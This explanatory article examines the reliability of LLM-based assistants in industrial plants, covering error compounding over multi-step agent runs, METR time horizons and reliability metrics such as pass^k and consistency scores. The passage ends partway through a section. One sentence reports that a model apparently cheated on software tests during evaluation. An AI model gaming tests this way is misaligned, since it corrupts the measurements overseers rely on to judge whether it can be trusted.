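# How Reliable Are LLM Assistants in Industrial Plants? Multi-Step Tasks and the Evidence Behind Reliability Claims

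## What an industrial assistant does and what it means to call it reliable

An industrial assistant is software, built on a large language model (LLM), that helps people run physical processes in places such as power stations and chemical plants. LLMs, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, take in text and produce text. In a plant, someone might ask why a pump stopped, and the assistant might respond with a page reference, a diagnosis or, in some research prototypes, a command to the equipment. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes current applications as early-stage and often tied to predefined workflows, and lists insufficient reliability among the main obstacles to going further.

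Calling an assistant reliable makes a claim about a probability. Whether that claim is sound depends on the assistant's task, the plant conditions, and what counts as an error.

### How a plant is controlled

In a tank where a chemical reaction gives off heat, a sensor measures the temperature. An automatic controller compares the reading with a target value, the setpoint, and opens or closes a cooling valve to bring the temperature to that target. Most such controllers use a formula called PID, which computes the valve position from the error (the difference between the reading and the setpoint), its total over time and its rate of change. A plant runs many of these control loops at once. Operators in a control room watch the trends and alarms, choose the setpoints, and start and stop equipment.

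A protection system backs up the controllers and operators. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, describes it as a set of trips and interlocks. A trip brings equipment to a safe state when a measurement passes a safe limit, for instance by cutting off the feed to the tank. An interlock blocks a control action that could cause a hazard, whether a person or a machine orders it. HSE asks that protection be independent enough of ordinary control that a single fault does not disable both.

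*OperAItor* (2026), a proposal for LLM agents in chemical plants, describes a control system that regulates normal operation and a safety system that guards against specified hazards, neither of which necessarily determines the best response to a fault. Operators have to work out what has gone wrong and intervene before the process reaches a protective shutdown. The knowledge they need is scattered across piping diagrams, interlock lists and informal procedures. Conventional recovery software works well for the faults its designers anticipated, but in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) see a use for language models in handling faults that no rule covers, because a model can read the documents that an operator would read.

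### How an agent works

An assistant that does more than answer a single question is usually an agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in a loop, calling software tools and reading the results. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, describes this loop. Ordinary software combines the task and the current state of the plant with a fixed prompt containing the standing instructions. The model produces text, which other ordinary software converts into a structured form, such as a database query or a machine command, and passes on. The result comes back as new text, and the cycle repeats.

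Each decision or tool call is a step, and one attempt at the whole task is a run. Suppose an operator asks why a tank is warming. The agent might fetch the last hour of temperatures, look up which valve cools the tank, compare the valve's commanded position with the measured flow, search the maintenance log, and then answer. That is one run of five steps. The tools can also include a digital twin, a computer model of that specific plant kept current with measured data, so the agent can test an action on the model before anyone carries it out.

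A PID controller with the same settings and the same history of readings always produces the same output, but an LLM often does not. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the American and Australian cyber-security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC with seven partner agencies, explains that engineers usually build some randomness into LLMs. An LLM can also produce plausible falsehoods. Vyas and colleagues report that, in a plant, an LLM may name components that do not exist, propose actions the equipment cannot perform, or disregard the limits of a valve or pump. They conclude that LLMs are unsuitable as direct controllers. One good run of an assistant therefore shows little about how the next will go.

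### Four levels of authority

What a mistake costs depends largely on what the plant permits the assistant to do.

At the lowest level of authority, an assistant finds and explains documents, for example to tell an engineer which signals can stop a turbine. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, report on such an assistant at two gas power plants. Their first prototype used a model that reads images to reconstruct the control logic from PDF printouts, and their second used an agent that planned its own searches through that logic. In both, the generative model added avoidable uncertainty and cost. In the version they deployed, fixed software searches a map of the logic, which at one site has 221,000 nodes across seven controllers. The LLM only helps classify the question and explains the evidence that the search returns. A wrong answer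 often wastes only the time it takes to open the source and see the error. After an incident, it can do much more harm, because a mistaken account of the cause sends the response in the wrong direction.

One level up, the assistant advises and a person acts. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) proposes such a system for a control room at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory. In its first phase, the assistant would offer context and suggestions but take no control action. In a plant, a typical task would be to explain an abnormal temperature and name the likely faults, an example from *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026). If the assistant blames a faulty sensor when the cooling is actually failing, the operator loses time in which the problem could still have been corrected. The operator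 may notice the error, but CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely on such a system can miss safety-critical information when the system misses it, so the human check is weaker than it appears.

At the next level the assistant changes setpoints within limits. Vyas and colleagues describe a reactor whose cooling is already at its maximum, where the sensible recovery is to reduce throughput, although it is tempting to demand more cooling. In that state, a temperature target can be within its permitted range and still be unreachable. A wrong choice may spoil product, cause an unnecessary shutdown or damage equipment. In their design the model only proposes actions, conventional controllers run the fast loops, and a separate checker accepts each proposal or rejects it, in which case the model can try again. A water tank experiment cited in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches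 for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* also supports leaving direct control to conventional controllers, because an LLM did much better at tuning a PID controller than at controlling the tank itself. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because trouble can escalate before the operators are aware of it.

The highest level is performing a protective function. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the main standard on the subject, uses an example to show how exact the requirement for such a function has to be. To keep a pressure vessel from rupturing, a valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar (IEC, 2022). A wrong answer, or a correct one that arrives after five seconds, means a burst vessel and possibly deaths. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be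 used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments, and Vyas and colleagues keep the model subordinate to the existing interlocks and safety systems.

Ren and colleagues use a different ladder, which ranks agents by what they can accomplish, in five levels from tool assistance to self-evolution. An agent's capability may not match its authority, meaning what the plant lets it do. A very able agent may have permission only to search manuals, and the technology doesn't prevent a careless owner from giving a weak agent write access to the controls.

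### Reliability, capability, accuracy and safety

HSE defines safety integrity as the probability that a safety-related system will satisfactorily perform its required function, under all stated conditions, within a stated period. An assistant's reliability can be defined similarly, but without the restriction to safety functions, as the probability that it completes a stated task under stated conditions without a stated kind of failure.

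Capability is a much weaker property than reliability. An assistant that diagnoses a blocked filter once in twenty attempts is capable of doing so, and a demonstration video shows only this kind of capability.

Accuracy, the average score on a set of test tasks, is a closer measure of reliability, but it doesn't show how failures are distributed. For example, two assistants could each score 80% across ten kinds of fault. One might handle eight kinds every time and always fail on the other two, while the other handles every kind four times out of five. Operators can learn not to ask the first assistant about the two faults it gets wrong, but they have to watch for errors from the second on every kind of fault. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, where they criticize the habit of reporting only mean success rates. They tested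 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, so choosing a stronger model doesn't guarantee reliability.

Safety concerns whether harm follows. An assistant that carries out a badly chosen setpoint change perfectly every time is reliable but dangerous, while an advisory assistant that returns nothing half the time is unreliable but fairly harmless if operators do not depend on it. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, for a profile that includes consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures. Their profile is useful for comparing agents, but the narrower sense lets a plant engineer compare an assistant with the failure probabilities of valves, alarms and people.

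The same assistant can be much more or less reliable depending on the conditions in the definition. Engineers call the mix of situations a system meets in use, and how often each occurs, its operational profile. Suppose an assistant correctly diagnoses 99% of routine alarms and 60% of alarms with two simultaneous faults (the figures are invented). On a test set split evenly between the two, it scores 79.5%. In a plant where 98% of alarms are routine, it is right about 98.2% of the time. During a major upset, when four in five alarms might involve two faults, that drops to about 68%. The figure for upsets may matter most, since people are most likely to want help with a diagnosis when the plant is behaving strangely.

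### The six parts of a complete claim

A phrase like "reliable operator support", which could appear in any product description, cannot be false because it specifies nothing that someone could test. A complete reliability claim has six parts.

1. The system version, which means the model and also its prompt, tools and documents. Vyas and colleagues note that providers of cloud models may change them without notice, and they recommend fixing the model identifier and logging it with every decision.
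2. The task, narrow enough that two engineers would agree on whether the assistant had done it.
3. The operating conditions, including the operational profile.
4. The definition of failure. It has to settle awkward cases such as a late answer, a refusal, or a correct diagnosis with a wrong valve number in it.
5. The number itself.
6. The confidence in the number, which depends on how much evidence lies behind it.

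With invented details filled in, the phrase becomes something like this:

> Version 2.3 of the assistant, with a fixed model build and the March edition of the alarm manual, diagnoses single-fault alarms on the distillation unit at steady load with all instruments working. The mix of alarms is the same as last year's. A diagnosis fails if its first two suggestions omit the true cause, if it names equipment that does not exist, or if it takes longer than 60 seconds. The probability of failure is below 5% per alarm, with 95% confidence, based on 7 failures in 300 alarms drawn at random from last year's log.

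This claim is much narrower, and it leaves out start-up, multiple faults, broken sensors and the severity of the seven failures. But it is now specific enough for a sceptical engineer to challenge, by asking who decided the true cause in each of the 300 cases and whether the developers had already used some of those alarms to tune the prompt. Vague specifications have also caused problems in older control technology. In an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, summarised by IEC, the specification was the primary cause in 44% of cases, more than any other phase of the system's life.

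### A scale for the numbers

Whether 5% is good or bad depends on the job. For the most demanding jobs, plant engineers have a scale in the standard IEC 61508, which sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that are rarely needed, which HSE puts at no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range of probabilities that the function fails when needed. The reciprocal of that probability is the risk reduction, the factor by which the function makes the accident rarer.

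| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

In an IEC example, a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lengthens that interval to about 800 years. The function fails once in 80 demands, a probability of 0.0125, which is SIL 1. One caption in IEC's overview puts a risk reduction of 80 in SIL 2, but the overview's own table puts it in SIL 1. For equipment, these failure probabilities are averages over time. HSE points out that the probability rises as hidden faults accumulate, until someone finds and repairs them.

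Human operators rank near the bottom of the scale. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about once in 10 demands. It allows 1 in 100 at best, where exceptional care has gone into alarms and training.

The invented assistant above, with a failure rate under 5%, would fall numerically within SIL 1 or better. Calling it a "SIL 1 assistant" would still misuse the standard, because a SIL belongs to a complete safety function, from sensor to valve, and brings requirements on design, fault tolerance and testing that no success rate can satisfy. A missed diagnosis is also a different kind of failure from a valve that stays shut while the pressure rises. For assistants, the bands are useful only for seeing how many factors of ten separate a test result from what engineers expect of a protective device. Such a result is one part of a safety case, the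 structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

An assistant that performs no safety function can still affect the safety calculation. HSE asks designers to count the failures of ordinary control equipment wherever those failures can make the protection system act more often. Suppose a protective function fails once in 200 demands and the plant makes a demand on it every 10 years. The accident then happens about once in 2,000 years. If an assistant's bad setpoints raise the demands to one a year, the accident happens about once in 200 years, even though the protective function works as well as before.

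## How errors accumulate over many steps

An agent has more chances to fail on a long job than on a short one. Suppose a run has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what came before, and nothing can undo an error. The run then succeeds only if every step does. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and n steps all succeed with probability p^n.

If an assistant gets each step right 99% of the time, it would get the five-step enquiry about the warming tank right about 95% of the time. That figure falls to 82% for a task with twenty steps and 37% for one with a hundred.

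| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99% |

The formula can also be solved for the per-step accuracy needed to reach a target success rate. For a 50-step run to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed with a probability of about 0.9998, which is about one error in 5,000 steps. When failures are rare, a run's failure rate is roughly n times the per-step failure rate, so a 1% failure rate over 50 steps requires a per-step failure rate of about 0.02%.

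Small improvements in per-step reliability can make much longer tasks feasible. With a 99% success rate per step, the chance of completing a run falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, this takes about 693 steps. A test of single steps would show that tenfold gain as less than one percentage point, which is why Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

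### What the formula leaves out

Real runs break every one of these assumptions, and the breaks don't all push the result the same way.

A long run is more likely to succeed if the agent can recover from its errors. An agent that looks up the wrong valve may notice that the flow data make no sense and look again. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, a step with 99% accuracy ruins the run only once in 1,000 times, and a hundred-step run succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. Checking each step and retrying the bad ones raises the success rate in the same way. In a plant, though, recovery depends on the equipment as well as the agent, because an agent can repeat a database query but can't recover vented gas.

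Differences in difficulty can make the success rate higher or lower than the formula gives. If 19 steps in a 20-step run never fail and one succeeds 80% of the time, the average is 99% per step, but the run succeeds 80% of the time, slightly below the formula's 82%. The loss is small, but that one step deserves all the engineering effort. Differences between whole tasks have the opposite effect. If half the tasks have steps that never fail and the other half have steps that succeed 98% of the time, the average is again 99%, but 57% of hundred-step runs succeed because the easy half always does.

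Early mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task in advance, so that they could fail only in execution. The models became more likely to err once their context contained their own earlier errors, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Larger models showed it too, but letting a model reason before it answered reduced it. If the first error ruins the run, as p^n assumes, later errors make no difference, so self-conditioning matters in runs that could still have been rescued. It also means that a value of p measured on single steps, each with a clean start, is probably too high for step 60 of a run that already contains errors.

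Some failures have little to do with the length of the task. An agent may decide at the start that a sensor has failed when the cooling has, then carry out the next forty steps correctly but for the wrong problem. If 5% of runs begin with such a misreading, the success rate is 0.95 × p^n, where p is the chance of getting each step right and n is the number of steps. Making the steps more reliable cannot raise that rate above 95%.

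Misreadings also make predictions from short tests unreliable. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its ten-step runs. If the failures came from individual steps, the formula predicts that it will complete 35% of hundred-step runs, but if they all came from misreadings at the start, the rate stays at 90%. The ten-step result is equally consistent with both explanations.

### Longer tasks in a large test

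Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) made the broadest measurements of how success changes with task duration, reported in *Beyond pass@1*. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long a person would need. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two agent designs, for 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler design, average success was 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of five to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

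Success falls as tasks take longer, but it doesn't keep falling as p^n does. The subject of the task explains part of this. On a score that gives partial credit, software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes a person the same time may need 15 to 25. For a plant, this suggests giving more weight to the number of steps in a procedure than to the time an operator takes to complete it.

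Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability decays faster than p^n, because an error at one step makes errors at the next more likely. Their results support this only weakly. They assume that a task in the third group is about four times as long as one in the first, and cite Qwen3 30B, a mid-sized model that scored 75.8% on short tasks. The formula predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, for the third group, and the model scored 22.2%. But in the same calculation for all ten models in their table, eight do better than predicted. At the half-hour mark, with a factor of two, six of the ten do worse. The comparison depends heavily on the length factor, which is a guess about how human minutes translate into agent steps.

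Khanal and colleagues also found that the share of runs by the model GLM-4.5 Air that ended before completing even the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They take this as a sign of linked errors. It could at least as easily be a failure to start a big task properly, which is closer to the misreading case than to slow accumulation.

Some of the decline may come from the test itself, because every run had a cap on its steps and on the text it could take in, and long tasks are more likely to hit a cap. The study also left out proprietary models, which the researchers expect to be more reliable, and included no tasks resembling plant work. Still, it shows that a score on short tasks is a poor guide to performance on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the best short-task score of the ten models, 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on the longest tasks, well behind three models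 that had scored slightly lower on short tasks.

### A million steps without an error

Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent at each boundary. They estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's score from 79.8%, its result on the longest tasks, to 92.9%, its result on the shortest. That estimate can't be right as it stands, because the segments' chances of failure add up. If a task is split into four short segments that must all succeed, multiplying their success rates gives 0.929^4, or about 74%, which is worse than leaving the task whole. Splitting helps when something catches a failed segment before the next one starts.

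*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes MAKER, a system tested on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. A single agent would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of finishing, and no ordinary agent comes close to that.

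MAKER splits the task into single moves and gives each one to a new agent that receives only that move. It samples answers until one is k votes ahead of every other, then makes that move. It also discards any response with visible signs of a problem. In the reported run, it completed the whole puzzle without a mistake.

Voting sharply reduces the chance of error at each move. Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time (an invented figure) and, as the worst case, all the wrong answers agree. If voting continues until one answer leads by k votes, the chance that the wrong answer wins is about (0.01/0.99)^k. With k = 4, that is about one in 100 million, so a run of a million moves succeeds about 99% of the time and uses roughly four model calls per move.

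This result depends on the votes being independent and the right answer being the most common one. Voting makes a usually correct model almost always correct, but if a model gets some step right only 40% of the time, the same vote raises its error rate on that step from 60% to about 83%. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes a related distinction between MAKER's votes, which it describes as random redundancy, and the sound local checks that the paper's own theory requires.

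The puzzle meets both conditions unusually well. Its rules are complete, and a short known procedure determines the correct next move. The positions of the disks are known exactly and give an agent all the information it needs. The disks don't move while the agents vote, and it is always clear whether two answers are the same move.

Plant work rarely meets the conditions that MAKER's voting method relies on. The agent knows the state of a reactor only through sensors, and a faulty reading would skew every vote. When the cause of an upset is unknown, nobody can list the steps in advance, because working out what to do next is most of the job. The temperature may also keep rising during the vote. Numerical answers can differ slightly, so it isn't clear whether 71.5 °C and 72 °C should count as the same vote. If a plant task does have rules as complete as the puzzle's, a few lines of ordinary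 code can usually follow them without a language model, much as the assistant at the two gas power plants left its searches to fixed software. MAKER's method looks most useful for clerical tasks, such as copying values from a long valve list, where a model is nearly always right and its errors are random.

### From steps to a half-life

Few published tests count steps, and the best-known series of measurements uses human working time instead. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success against the human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the resulting figure, the 50% time horizon, which is the human working time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed on half the tasks. Human time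 serves here as a measure of task difficulty, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that something very like p^n could explain these curves. In his account, an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in each minute of human-equivalent work, however much it has already done. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. An 80% success rate requires tasks about a third as long as the half-life, 90% a seventh, 99% a seventieth, and 99.9% a seven-hundredth.

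For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of about a quarter close enough to the predicted third, given the noise. He did not formally compare the curves and wrote that such a comparison was needed. People in the same data did better on long tasks than a half-life would predict. About half succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at twelve hours, but more than 20% succeeded at that length. They may have been better at repairing their mistakes, or the group may have mixed strong and weak performers.

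Ord changed his mind within a year. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall during a task, and found a falling hazard for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that agents probably become less likely to fail per minute as they work. If that held in a plant, an operator could reasonably watch the assistant a little less closely after the opening steps.

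But a falling curve doesn't show that any single run gets safer. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, most of the runs that last a long time are on easy tasks, so the failure rate across all runs drops even though it never changes within one. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves METR fits can't show whether a run gets safer, because a falling, a constant and a rising hazard within a run can all produce exactly the same curve, provided it is not too steep.

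Repeated runs of the same task show how much of the variation lies between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao used such repeated runs to estimate the hazard within a task. In METR's older data release, the results for all five leading models count against a constant or falling hazard. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. With only the tasks that people had completed under timing, the results were unclear for all ten leading models. Even a rising hazard might only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time does. Zhao's analysis also rests on assumptions that can't be tested with these data, so we don't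 yet know whether the fortieth step of a run is more likely to go wrong than the fourth. To find out, someone would have to run the same task at several lengths.

### From 50% to 80%

The 80% horizon matters more for a plant than the 50% horizon, because an operator would hardly use an assistant they could trust only half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizon calculated from the same curve is about 1 hour 10 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the task by a factor of about ten, whereas a constant hazard would shorten it by a factor of about three.

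Both numbers are uncertain. METR estimates that correcting errors in the human task times changes the two figures to 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of six. Excluding public tasks lowers the 50% figure to 7 hours 11 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for the 50% figure ran from 5 to 66 hours.

METR's test no longer measures newer models reliably. METR estimates the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because only five of its 228 tasks are that long. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026).

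None of these horizons applies to a control room. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Using the same method, METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Reading an operator's screen is arguably closer to those tasks than to writing code. The size of the drop between the 50% and 80% horizons might still apply.

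### Why nobody can read 99.9% off the curve

METR publishes no horizons for success rates above 80%, but its curve can be extended to the higher rates that industrial users care about. The horizon at any success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls with task length. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. The table compares the results with those from a constant hazard with the same starting point. The last two rows are extrapolation.

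| Required success | Constant hazard | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 0.4 seconds |

At 99.9% reliability, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, and 0.4 seconds of human work is too short to be a useful task. Dropping the constant-hazard model because it misses the 80% figure would not remove the uncertainty. The Weibull curve fits METR's data almost as well as METR's own curve, and Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the length. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

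Failures on easy tasks make the problem worse, because a handful of them can shift the whole fitted curve. METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes and fitted the curve again. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. METR also tried capping the success rate at 99.5% for tasks of any length, a limit based loosely on human error rates. If agents do have such a ceiling, there is no 99.9% horizon, because they can't reach that success rate on even the shortest tasks.

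Measuring the figure directly would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and METR says the result would be far more sensitive to broken tasks. For example, if one test in 200 wrongly rejects a correct answer, a perfect agent scores 99.5%.

Even a well-measured average could mislead a plant, because it doesn't show whether an assistant always fails on the same tasks, as with the two assistants that both scored 80%. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model that lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and found that METR's 80% horizons were off by about a factor of ten. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that such differences are large. If an agent never solves a plant's most important fault, a shorter procedure won't help, and only repeated runs on that fault would reveal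 the problem.

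## What agent tests measure beyond the success rate

Most agent tests run each task once and report the share that succeeded. An assistant with an 80% success rate might always fail on the same faults or fail occasionally on all of them, and only repeated runs of each task can show which.

The usual measure for repeated runs is pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. For a task with success rate p, pass^k is p raised to the power k. For a set of tasks, it is the average of those results. The table gives pass^k for two sets of ten tasks that both have an average success rate of 80%.

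| Runs that must all succeed | Eight tasks always succeed, two always fail | Every task succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% |
| 5 | 80% | 33% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% |

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. With five runs, it reverses the ranking, since the first set still scores 80% but the second scores 99.97%. Pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the correct run, whereas an operator who asks once about each alarm needs pass^k.

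Estimating pass^k takes at least k runs per task. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%. Real agents usually fall between the two columns. GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, so its pass^k on those tasks would level off near a third as k grew.

But pass^k counts a harmless refusal and a dangerous command as the same failure, and every run takes place under the same conditions. Other measures are needed to show how serious the failures are and how the agent performs when conditions change.

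### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues derived four dimensions of reliability from how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their systems: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measured these dimensions on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off wherever the model allowed it.

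Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the table above, the first set scores 1 and the second 0.36. Testing each task five times overstates the second set's consistency, giving an expected score of about 0.49, because a task that usually succeeds will often succeed five times in a row.

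Two further scores compare the frequency and order of action types across runs, and a third measures variation in time and cost. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, including the newest. Agents tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order. On GAIA, the amount of computation used for the same question also varied widely.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1, so an agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail, renamed and reformatted the data that tools return, and had a language model reword each request in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. Most models scored close to 1 on the first two changes. Rewording lowered scores more, especially on GAIA, and the size of the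 drop varied widely between models.

The high scores for tool failures may overstate how well the agents handle them. The test was set to disrupt 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode, the test software retries a disrupted call up to three times before the agent receives an error. The retries have a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. If the software ran that way, agents received an error on only about one call in 50.

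Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence helps a user decide when to trust it. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration is how closely those ratings match actual success rates. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. An assistant that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but an operator can't use its ratings to decide which diagnoses to check.

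The overall predictability score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Calibration improved clearly in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the latest models. Even on τ-bench, setting aside low-confidence answers worked no better for most models than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modestly able to identify their own failures.

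The safety score measures how often an agent breaks a stated rule and how serious the consequences are. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the violations. Recent models committed far fewer violations than older ones, and most of theirs were minor or medium. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

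These severity weights would not suit a plant, because they count a severe violation as only four times as bad as a minor one. An agent with minor violations in 10% of tasks gets the same score, 0.975, as one with severe violations in 2.5%. If the severe violation is a burst vessel and the minor one is a mislabelled trend, the first is far more than four times as bad. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters.

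### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Across models released from March 2024 to May 2026, it rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

Part of that gap comes from how Rabanser and colleagues built the score. Robustness to tool failures and to reformatted data makes up two-ninths of the total, and most models were already near the maximum on both. Another two-ninths depends on whether an agent takes the same route and uses the same resources each time, which it can fail to do while getting every answer right. Outcome consistency, the part closest to what a plant operator would call reliability, counts for only one-ninth.

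The outcome formula can also give a better agent a lower score. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Its accuracy is 60% and its outcome consistency is 1, the maximum. A better agent also succeeds half the time on each of the tasks that the first one always failed. Accuracy rises to 80%, but consistency falls to 0.6, even though the better agent is no less likely to succeed on any task. Pass^5 rises slightly, from 60% to 61%. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, but a small model that always fails the hard tasks also scores 1 for consistency on them.

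Other choices have the opposite effect. The predictability score rises with an agent's accuracy, as well as with how well the agent judges its own accuracy. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence scores 0.95, while one that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence scores 0.84. Switching off randomness may also make agents look steadier than they are in normal use.

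The overall score is a poor guide to how far reliability lags, but the variation between runs is real. Readers found a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation in an earlier version of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues, so any figures quoted from that version need checking. In the current version, Rabanser and colleagues also respond to the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of a model that never fails, but point out that current models are far from that. A plant comparing two assistants would learn more from their success rates on each type of fault, over repeated runs, than from any combined score.

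### Broken tools and reworded requests

A plant assistant will have to handle slow databases, missing readings and requests phrased in many different ways, often at the same time. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested such combinations on 20 office and customer-service tasks with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Software checked the final state, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking, so no language model was needed to judge the result.

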